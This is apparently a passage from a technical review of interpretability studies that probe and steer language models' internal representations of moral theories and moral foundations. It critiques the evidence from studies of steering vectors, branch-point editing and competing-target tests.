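In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine and two patients who need it: a ten-year-old child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Both questions are about whether it is acceptable to treat the 70-year-old. The rule question includes the statement that the doctor must follow the first-come-first-served rule, and the right answer is "acceptable". The consequence question instead includes the statement that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, and the right answer is "unacceptable".

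A model that relied on a single signal for good and bad would get exactly one question right in each pair. Before any steering, Qwen answered four of the ten rule questions and eight of the ten consequence questions correctly. With 12 right answers across ten pairs, it must have got both questions right in at least two pairs. It could evidently change its verdict on an act to suit the question, though not often. But the two questions in a pair also supply different facts, such as the 60 years of life, so the model may have responded to those facts and not to the type of reasoning.

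Shi then added the question direction to the activations. The model answered seven of the rule questions correctly, three more than before, and none of its answers to the consequence questions changed. Shi takes this as evidence against a general bias towards saying "acceptable", which should have changed answers of both types. But with ten questions of each type, a three-to-none split in changed answers would arise by chance about one time in five. Shi acknowledges that the sample is small and that the model's confidence in its answers to the consequence questions may have been too high for the added direction to change them.

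The evidence on bias is also mixed. Shi writes in the discussion that adding the direction made "acceptable" more likely in all four cells of the design. If so, a general bias towards "acceptable" could have corrected the answers to rule questions where "acceptable" was right. Elsewhere, for the same layer and strength, one set of results on permissive rule questions shows a shift of 2.0 towards "acceptable" and another shows a shift of 1.1 away from it, so it is hard to be sure which way the direction shifts answers.

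Other tests suggest that the question direction depends heavily on wording. On 32 new, freshly worded items, the probe identified the type of question 59% of the time, which is consistent with guessing, while a simple search for telltale words was right 75% of the time. When Shi left ETHICS deontology out of the training data and tested the probe on it, accuracy was 52%. In that part of the dataset, both types of question begin in almost the same way. When a prompt suggested neither type of reasoning, a model's position along the direction did not predict which type it used.

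Shi cautions that a model whose activations separate the two conditions has distinguished "two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". None of the questions tested for a theory's own commitments, such as adding up everyone's well-being or acting only on principles that everyone could follow. The experiment is the best attempt so far to separate verdicts from types of reasoning, but it mostly separates verdicts from types of question.

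### Care and loyalty are not moral theories

More studies have mapped moral foundations than moral theories. The foundations come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns that drive people's moral judgments. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, sometimes with liberty as a sixth. Each has an opposite, such as harm for care and betrayal for loyalty.

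A foundation describes what someone is concerned about, while a moral theory explains what makes an act right. A theory can draw on several foundations, and different theories can share them. Kant and Mill could both care about the person hiding in the householder's room, but they disagree about whether that concern can justify a lie. A model could therefore have very different directions for care and loyalty and still treat deontology and utilitarianism alike, or the reverse. Reblitz-Richardson makes the same distinction but calls foundations "frameworks", a word many papers use for moral theories.

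To find the directions, he fitted a probe for each of six foundations in OLMo-2 1B. Each probe learned to tell sentences about that foundation from neutral sentences with a similar length, structure and topic. The average cosine between the six directions was about 0.26 in the middle and later layers. For six directions with that average cosine, the share of their squared length that lies along a common axis is

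(1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6 ≈ 38%,

compared with about 17% for six unrelated directions. The foundations therefore have a common part, but most of each direction is its own.

Reblitz-Richardson checked whether any set of probes would show such a common part. He fitted six more probes in the same way for non-moral properties, including sentiment, tense and grammatical correctness, and their average cosine was only 0.013. But a researcher could easily create a common part by accident. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral properties with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each its own, the average cosine rose to 0.53 because all six directions pointed away from the same sentences.

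The common part grew early in training. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, 0.34 after 5,000 steps and 0.29 after 36,000. The model seems to have first learned what the foundations have in common and then separated them a little. A larger model from the same family, when fully trained, also had distinct directions with a common part.

But this common part may indicate only that a text is morally charged, not whether it describes something good or bad, because the probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones. A cruel act and a kind act might both score highly. To find a direction for good and bad, a researcher would have to compare good and bad acts within each foundation.

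The common part could also be emotional. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal tend to be upsetting, and Reblitz-Richardson ran no control with emotional but non-moral sentences. Sentiment was one of his six non-moral properties, but a low cosine between sentiment and grammar does not show whether the moral directions contain emotion. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) describes a method that could test this. The researchers wrote a short story for each of nine emotions, generated 50 paraphrases of each, and used the average activations to build an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. In seven of the 14 models they tested, including six sizes of Qwen3, the axis correlated above 0.85 with people's ratings. If removing such an axis from the foundation directions also removed their common part, that part would be emotional and not specifically moral.

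Directions for the same foundation can also differ between datasets. Reblitz-Richardson built a second dataset from short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The care directions from the two datasets had a cosine of 0.19, and the authority directions had a cosine of 0.07. Within his own dataset, directions for different foundations had cosines of around 0.4 when he built them by the same method. The choice of dataset therefore affected a direction at least as much as the choice of foundation, though the second dataset had only five scenarios per foundation. If a "deontology direction" from one dataset differs from a "utilitarianism direction" from another, much of the difference probably comes from the datasets.

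### How a comparison can remove the shared part

Yu and colleagues studied five moral foundations in 14 models and put more weight on the differences. They argue that the separate directions support the view that morality has several independent dimensions, against theories that reduce it to harm. But their method was bound to emphasise separation, because they built the direction for care by taking the average activations for scenarios about care and subtracting the average for scenarios about the other foundations, or for breaches of social convention.

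If every foundation's activations consist of a common part *s* and a specific part, this subtraction gives

(*s* + *d*_care) − (*s* + *d*_others) = *d*_care − *d*_others.

The common part is already gone when the angles are measured. Comparing foundations with breaches of convention has a similar effect. People also disapprove of wearing pyjamas to a funeral, so the subtraction removes whatever disapproval the two have in common. Reblitz-Richardson's results are therefore consistent with those of Yu and colleagues, because he compared each foundation with neutral text, which keeps the common part, while Yu and colleagues used comparisons that cancel much of it.

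Yu and colleagues tested their directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In every base model, the directions separated the labelled posts from a comparison set for all five foundations, although the weakest separations were not far above chance. Steering along a direction raised or lowered the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and the effect grew steadily with steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also changed answers about political views and broader personal values, even though each direction was built to be specific to one foundation.

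Training the base models to chat changed these directions differently in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It made the care foundation easier to separate in Llama but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen. The cause is unclear because the companies used different training data and methods. But conclusions about cross-theory transfer drawn from Llama alone could easily be wrong for Qwen.

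### Where deontologists and utilitarians overlap

Cintas and colleagues compared moral theories directly, but treated them as personas rather than methods of judgment. They used 14 collections of statements, each written from the point of view of one persona. Five of the personas hold ethical positions: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, cultural relativism and moral nihilism, the view that nothing is really right or wrong. The others have political views or personality traits. For each persona, the team took 300 statements it would agree with and 300 it would not, and recorded a model's activations at the end of each statement.

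The team tested three models, and in all of them the personas differed most in the final third of the layers. The team then searched the last layer of Llama-3-8B, which represents each statement as 4,096 numbers, for the numbers most characteristic of each persona. The ethical personas shared 17.6% of the numbers, or about 720, which was more than the political or personality personas shared. The political personas had the most numbers that were characteristic of only one persona, at 2.1–5.5%.

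This fits the idea that moral theories have much in common inside a model, but the common part need not be a judgment of good and bad. Utilitarianism and moral nihilism were among the positions that overlapped, and they are unlikely to share a moral verdict, since a utilitarian thinks that many acts are right or wrong and a nihilist thinks that none are. Statements about the two may produce similar activations because they share a subject and its vocabulary.

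## Can a steering vector move a model toward one theory alone?

If moral theories share much of their internal representation, a steering vector built for one of them might move a model towards the others too. Tlaie's *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (2024) reported reliably steering a model towards different ethical schools. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) set a chosen balance between two theories, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological. But a later test of simpler vectors found that a Kantian vector and a utilitarian one had almost the same effect. The last two results conflict less than they seem to, because Yuan and colleagues mainly measured which theory an answer names, while the later test measured which theory it applies.

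### Looking for branch points

In each layer of a language model, attention heads gather information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network then processes it through thousands of units. Yuan and colleagues looked for "branch points", layers where utilitarian and deontological processing use the same attention heads but different units.

To find the shared heads, they fitted probes to each head's output on the deontology and utilitarian tasks in ETHICS, and kept the heads whose probes predicted the labels well enough on both. They chose the units without any moral examples. For each theory, they took the model's output vector for the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism" and picked the units whose weights aligned with it most. To favour utilitarianism, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units linked only to deontology and left everything else connected.

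The branch points are less distinctive than the term suggests. In Llama-2-7B, 25 of the 32 layers qualified as branch points. In an average layer, the utilitarian and deontological sets each contained about 30% of the units, and 9.9% of the units were in both. Two unrelated sets of the same sizes would have about 9.3% of the units in common. The overlap was also close to chance in the other two models, so two words unrelated to ethics might have produced much the same branching.

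The team tested the method on 495 summaries of personal conflicts from Reddit. The model had to give a verdict and a one-sentence reason beginning "From a deontology perspective" or "From a utilitarianism perspective". The utilitarian score is the probability that the model continues "From a" with the start of "utilitarianism", divided by the probability that it continues with the start of either theory's name.

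| Model | Score with no blocking | Deontology blocked | Utilitarianism blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Five of the six changes went in the intended direction, most by a wide margin. Yuan and colleagues describe Vicuna's response to blocking deontology as milder, but the model's utilitarian score fell by 20 points.

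### Setting the balance

For finer control, Yuan and colleagues ran each model on about 14,000 other Reddit conflicts, blocking each theory in turn, and recorded the activations. They then used common spatial patterns, a technique from brain-wave research, to find two directions in each branch-point layer. The utilitarian direction *u* maximizes the ratio of the activations' variance with deontology blocked to their variance with utilitarianism blocked. The deontological direction *d* maximizes the inverse ratio. Using a ratio keeps variation common to both conditions from dominating the directions.

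While the model writes, the method edits the activations *h* so that the scores *k*(*u*·*h*) and *k*(*d*·*h*), passed through a softmax, match the chosen weights α_U and α_D. With *a* = *d* − *u*, the smallest edit that achieves this is

*h*′ = *h* + [(1/*k*) ln(α_D/α_U) − *a*·*h*] *a* / ‖*a*‖².

Suppose *k* is 1 and the target is 80% utilitarian. Then *a*·*h*′ must equal ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If *a*·*h* is 0.50, the edit lowers it by 1.89. If it is already −1.39, the edit does nothing. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount in both cases.

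The formula sets a balance inside the model, but the model's answers might not match it. The team checked this by comparing the average utilitarian score with the target at eleven settings from 0% to 100%. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, calculated from the published deviations.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the two weights | 15.1 | 17.4 |
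| Steering the best attention heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Steering one layer, with directions taken from prompts | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The method was less accurate on Yi-1.5-6B, with an average gap of 8.6 points. On Vicuna, it worked only after the team blocked whichever theory had the lower weight. The edits mostly preserved arithmetic, factual knowledge and translation, although performance dropped in Vicuna and Yi when the target was close to fully deontological.

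Prompting did badly only on mixtures of theories. When the prompt gave all the weight to one theory, Llama named that theory essentially every time, slightly more often than with the edit. When the utilitarian target was 70%, however, its utilitarian score was 91%, and when the target was 30%, the score was 3%. The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to "Break close cases in favor of the higher-weight framework," which would lead an obedient model to name the favoured theory more often than its weight implied. The results therefore show no advantage for the edit over a plain instruction in moving a model towards one theory alone.

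### Naming a theory and applying it

A model could write "utilitarianism" instead of "deontology" and then give the same reason. As in *MoralReason*, a higher score for one theory necessarily means a lower score for the other. Yuan and colleagues also picked the units by their alignment with the theories' names, which makes it more likely that the method acts on the names themselves.

Two further checks suggest that more than the theory's name changed. People read 100 sentences from each of two models and judged that the reason matched the named theory in 81% of Llama's sentences and 85% of Vicuna's. But the check included no sentences with the names swapped, so it's unclear how often people would have accepted the wrong theory. Some reasons could fit more than one theory, such as "I broke my promise and my sister was badly hurt."

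The prompt in the other check didn't include the name of any moral theory. Llama had to choose between A, never violating rights or duties, and B, maximising overall welfare even if this sometimes violates a right. It chose B 73% of the time when the target was 70%, and 23% of the time when the target was 30%. This is better evidence that the edit affects moral priorities, but all 495 answers at each setting were to the same question, and A was always the deontological option.

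A fixed answer order matters because steering can push a model toward an answer's label rather than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then reassigned the letters. The vectors mostly still pushed the model toward the old letter rather than the old meaning, though meaning had more influence on a dataset of everyday social judgments. Yuan and colleagues did not build their directions from lettered answers, so this problem is less likely to affect them, but swapping A and B would have ruled it out.

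Changing which theory the model names could also change the reasons it gives. Once a model has written "From a deontology perspective", it continues from those words much as it would from a prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering, sometimes at a single token, often has much of the effect of steering throughout an answer. Yuan and colleagues' edit might therefore produce genuinely deontological reasons mainly by making the model name deontology first.

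### Comparing a vector with its competitor

Researchers usually compare a steered model with an unsteered one or with one steered by a random vector. If a Kantian vector makes answers more Kantian than both, it may still have made them more theoretical in general. To test which theory the steered answers apply, Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun compare the Kantian vector with a utilitarian vector built in the same way in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They call this the competing-target test. Goyal and Daumé had already examined whether steering leaves closely related properties unchanged in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), but for one intervention and one target at a time.

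Xu and Sun used Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They gave each model 64 dilemmas from MoReBench and MoralChoice, once with a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and once with an instruction that also defined Kantian deontology and asked the model to apply it. For each dilemma, they took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the end of the prompt, in layer 20 of 32, and averaged these differences to get the Kantian vector. They built the utilitarian vector the same way, using a definition of act utilitarianism. Two other ways of turning the differences into vectors gave nearly the same directions.

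A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every free-text answer for both theories. For each theory, it gave 0 to 2 points for using the theory's standard, 0 to 2 for applying it to the situation and 0 to 2 for using it to support the conclusion, then divided the total by six. Naming a theory earned no points, and an answer could score highly on both. In one situation, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's answer scored 0.83 on both theories. When OLMo was instructed to use Kantian deontology, its answer scored 1.00 for deontology and 0.00 for utilitarianism. With either vector, both scores stayed at 0.83.

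Let *Y_T*(*v*) be an answer's score on theory *T* when vector *v* is added. The specificity of a pair of vectors is

½ {[*Y_K*(*v_K*) − *Y_K*(*v_U*)] + [*Y_U*(*v_U*) − *Y_U*(*v_K*)]},

where *K* is Kantian deontology and *U* is utilitarianism. These invented scores show why the comparison matters:

| Vector added | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Kantian | 0.70 | 0.58 |
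| Utilitarian | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, but the utilitarian vector raises it by 0.18, so the specificity is only 0.02. Averaging over both theories keeps the result from depending much on which vector is stronger overall, because a stronger Kantian vector would increase the difference on the Kantian score and reduce the difference on the utilitarian score.

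Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point rubric. They classed a pair as below this margin only if its one-sided 95% upper confidence bound was below the margin and a second statistical test confirmed the result. This is stricter than failing to find a significant difference, which could just mean the sample was too small.

Xu and Sun tested the vectors on eight situations they had not used to build them. All six combinations of method and dose fell below the margin in every model. They then repeated the main combination on 24 more situations, and the table gives the results for all 32. The prompting column shows the difference between the scores when an instruction named one theory and when it named the other.

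| Model | Specificity of the vectors (95% interval) | Same measure for prompting | Pairs of identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021 (0.006 to 0.037) | 0.81 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.012 (−0.005 to 0.030) | 0.90 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.001 (−0.012 to 0.014) | 0.97 | 33% |

Prompting raised one theory's score and lowered the other's, but the steering vectors either moved both scores in the same direction or barely moved them. Some pairs of vectors produced the same answer word for word, so no judge could tell them apart. In Qwen, though, most of the identical answers on the first eight situations also matched the unsteered model's answer, so the vectors often had no effect there.

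"Interchangeable" means too similar to be useful, not exactly equal. Llama's interval excludes zero, but its specificity is less than 3% of the effect of prompting. The doses were also modest, at most a sixth to a half of the average change that the defining instruction made to the activations. At the full size of that change, the estimates were still only 0.02 or 0.03, but the intervals for OLMo and Qwen were too wide to rule out a useful effect. At twice that size, the estimate for OLMo's pair reached 0.14, though the quality of its answers fell somewhat. Even then, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more.

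### The part that separates the theories

To see why the vectors act alike, Xu and Sun split them into a shared component *s* and a specific component *d* (unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' direction *d*):

*s* = (*v_K* + *v_U*)/2 and *d* = (*v_K* − *v_U*)/2,

so that *v_K* = *s* + *d* and *v_U* = *s* − *d*. If both vectors have length one and the cosine between them is *c*, then ‖*d*‖² = (1 − *c*)/2 and ‖*s*‖² = (1 + *c*)/2. With a cosine of 0.87,

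‖*d*‖² = (1 − 0.87)/2 = 0.065 and ‖*d*‖ ≈ 0.255.

The specific component, which separates Kant from utilitarianism, holds 6.5% of the Kantian vector's squared length, and the shared component holds the rest. Adding the vector therefore moves the activations nearly four times as far along the shared component as along the specific one. Across the three models, the specific component's share was 5–8%.

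A short component of a vector can produce most of the vector's effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a component with 15.4% of a vector's squared length kept 96.3% of the vector's effect on the choice of letter. Xu and Sun therefore also tested the direction of *d* separately.

At its natural size, *d* produced about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random vector the same length as the full Kantian or utilitarian vector. Larger multiples of *d* produced a quarter to four tenths of the effect before the answers lost too much coherence or factual accuracy, while random vectors of comparable size produced at most an eighth. At eight times the natural size, Llama and Qwen reached just under half of prompting's effect, but their answers were worse, and OLMo kept writing until it hit the length limit. The models therefore have a direction that moves their reasoning towards one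 theory and away from the other, but the usual way of building a vector mostly captures something else.

### A request to use a theory

Xu and Sun read the shared component as a request to apply some theory, rather than as moral valence, the general good-or-bad signal. In all three models, it aligned more closely with an instruction to use an unnamed ethical theory than with a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the definitions. Virtue ethics and two contract-based theories shared it too. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective also had a common component, and its cosine with the ethical one was about 0.7. Moral valence would not explain this similarity well, because thinking like an economist doesn't involve judging an act good or bad.

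Xu and Sun's method of building the vectors also favours their reading. They presented each dilemma under both the neutral and the theory instruction, so whatever the model represented about how good or bad the acts were should mostly cancel in the subtraction. For the same reason, the result is not evidence against a representation of moral valence or the shared endorsement subspace that *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* describes.

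The request does not seem neutral between the theories. Adding the shared component alone moved answers towards Kant in all three models, by a seventh to a third as much as prompting did. Random vectors of the same length also moved answers towards Kant, by about a tenth as much as prompting, and the shared component's effect was clearly larger than theirs only in OLMo. A utilitarian vector can therefore make an answer more Kantian because it contains this component.

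Xu and Sun tested whether any two vectors built this way would look interchangeable by building vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. These had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for the moral theories, so the specific component held 25–40% of their squared length. At twice their natural size, they had a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28, and each moved answers towards its own tone, so the test can detect vectors that work. Tone may be an easier target, though, because optimism and pessimism are opposites, while one answer can give both Kantian and utilitarian reasons, as OLMo's answer about the teacher did.

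### Why instructions work better

Prompting has also beaten steering on other topics. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested two small Google models on sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and prompting outperformed every steering method they tried. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the gap depends on the target. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting the same kind of model, but 51.4 on imitating public figures, where prompting scored 89.1. Reasoning like a Kantian may be more like imitating a public figure, since both take specific knowledge, while optimism is closer to a personality trait. This could explain the difference between the theory and tone vectors, but nobody has tested it.

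Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, suggest another reason. They measured how an instruction changes a model's activations at each token and found large changes at some tokens and hardly any at others. An ordinary steering vector makes the same change at every token. They trained interventions that vary the change from token to token, and the best of these matched or beat prompting on several tests. On one set of AxBench concepts, their method scored 1.12 out of 2, compared with 1.08 for prompting and 0.32 for an ordinary difference vector. A trained intervention might therefore separate the moral theories better than Xu and Sun's fixed vectors.

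An instruction also stays in the prompt, where the model can draw on it for every word it writes. Xu and Sun took a neutral prompt and replaced the activations at its last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that defined one of the theories. The model's predictions for the next word then matched those under the real instruction, but its full answers showed almost none of the instruction's effect. The information that keeps an answer consistent with the theory evidently comes mostly from the words of the instruction, rather than from a summary at the end of the prompt.

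### What remains of the positive claim

Xu and Sun's evidence is limited to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no person checked the scores. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored part of the main test and put every combination it scored in the same class as the first judge had, but the two judges' Kantian scores correlated only weakly, at 0.22 to 0.34. The scores also cover only the reasons in an answer, not its verdict, so a vector could change what the householder decides to do without changing the scores.

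The study did not fine-tune any model. Training can change how a model processes every token in every layer, so the failure of one added vector to separate the theories does not mean that training on Kant's verdicts would also fail, or that it would change utilitarian answers.

The results challenge one inference in *Where Paths Split*, that a higher score for utilitarianism means more utilitarian reasoning. To support that inference, researchers would need to score the same free-text answers for both theories. Shi's direction for rule and consequence questions also lacks this comparison. Xu and Sun found that a direction taken from the contrast between the two theories, the kind of contrast Yuan and colleagues use, recovered only about a tenth of prompting's effect when they added it to one layer at its natural size.

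Yuan and colleagues' finding that they can control which theory a model names still stands, as does their accuracy on mixtures. Xu and Sun did not test Yuan and colleagues' method, which avoids several weaknesses of a simple vector by limiting the influence of shared variation, adjusting its strength at each token and editing most of the layers. Each of these differences could affect the results. When Yuan and colleagues edited only the best layer in Llama, the average gap from the target rose from 2.2 to 10.3 points. When they took their directions from prompts naming each theory, the gap rose to about 39 points, which fits Xu and Sun's finding that vectors built from such prompts separate the theories poorly.

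A direct test would be to apply Yuan and colleagues' edit to dilemmas without requiring the model to name a theory at the start of its answer. If the edit works as they describe, a model steered fully towards utilitarianism should justify the householder's lie by the life it saves and stop appealing to duty.
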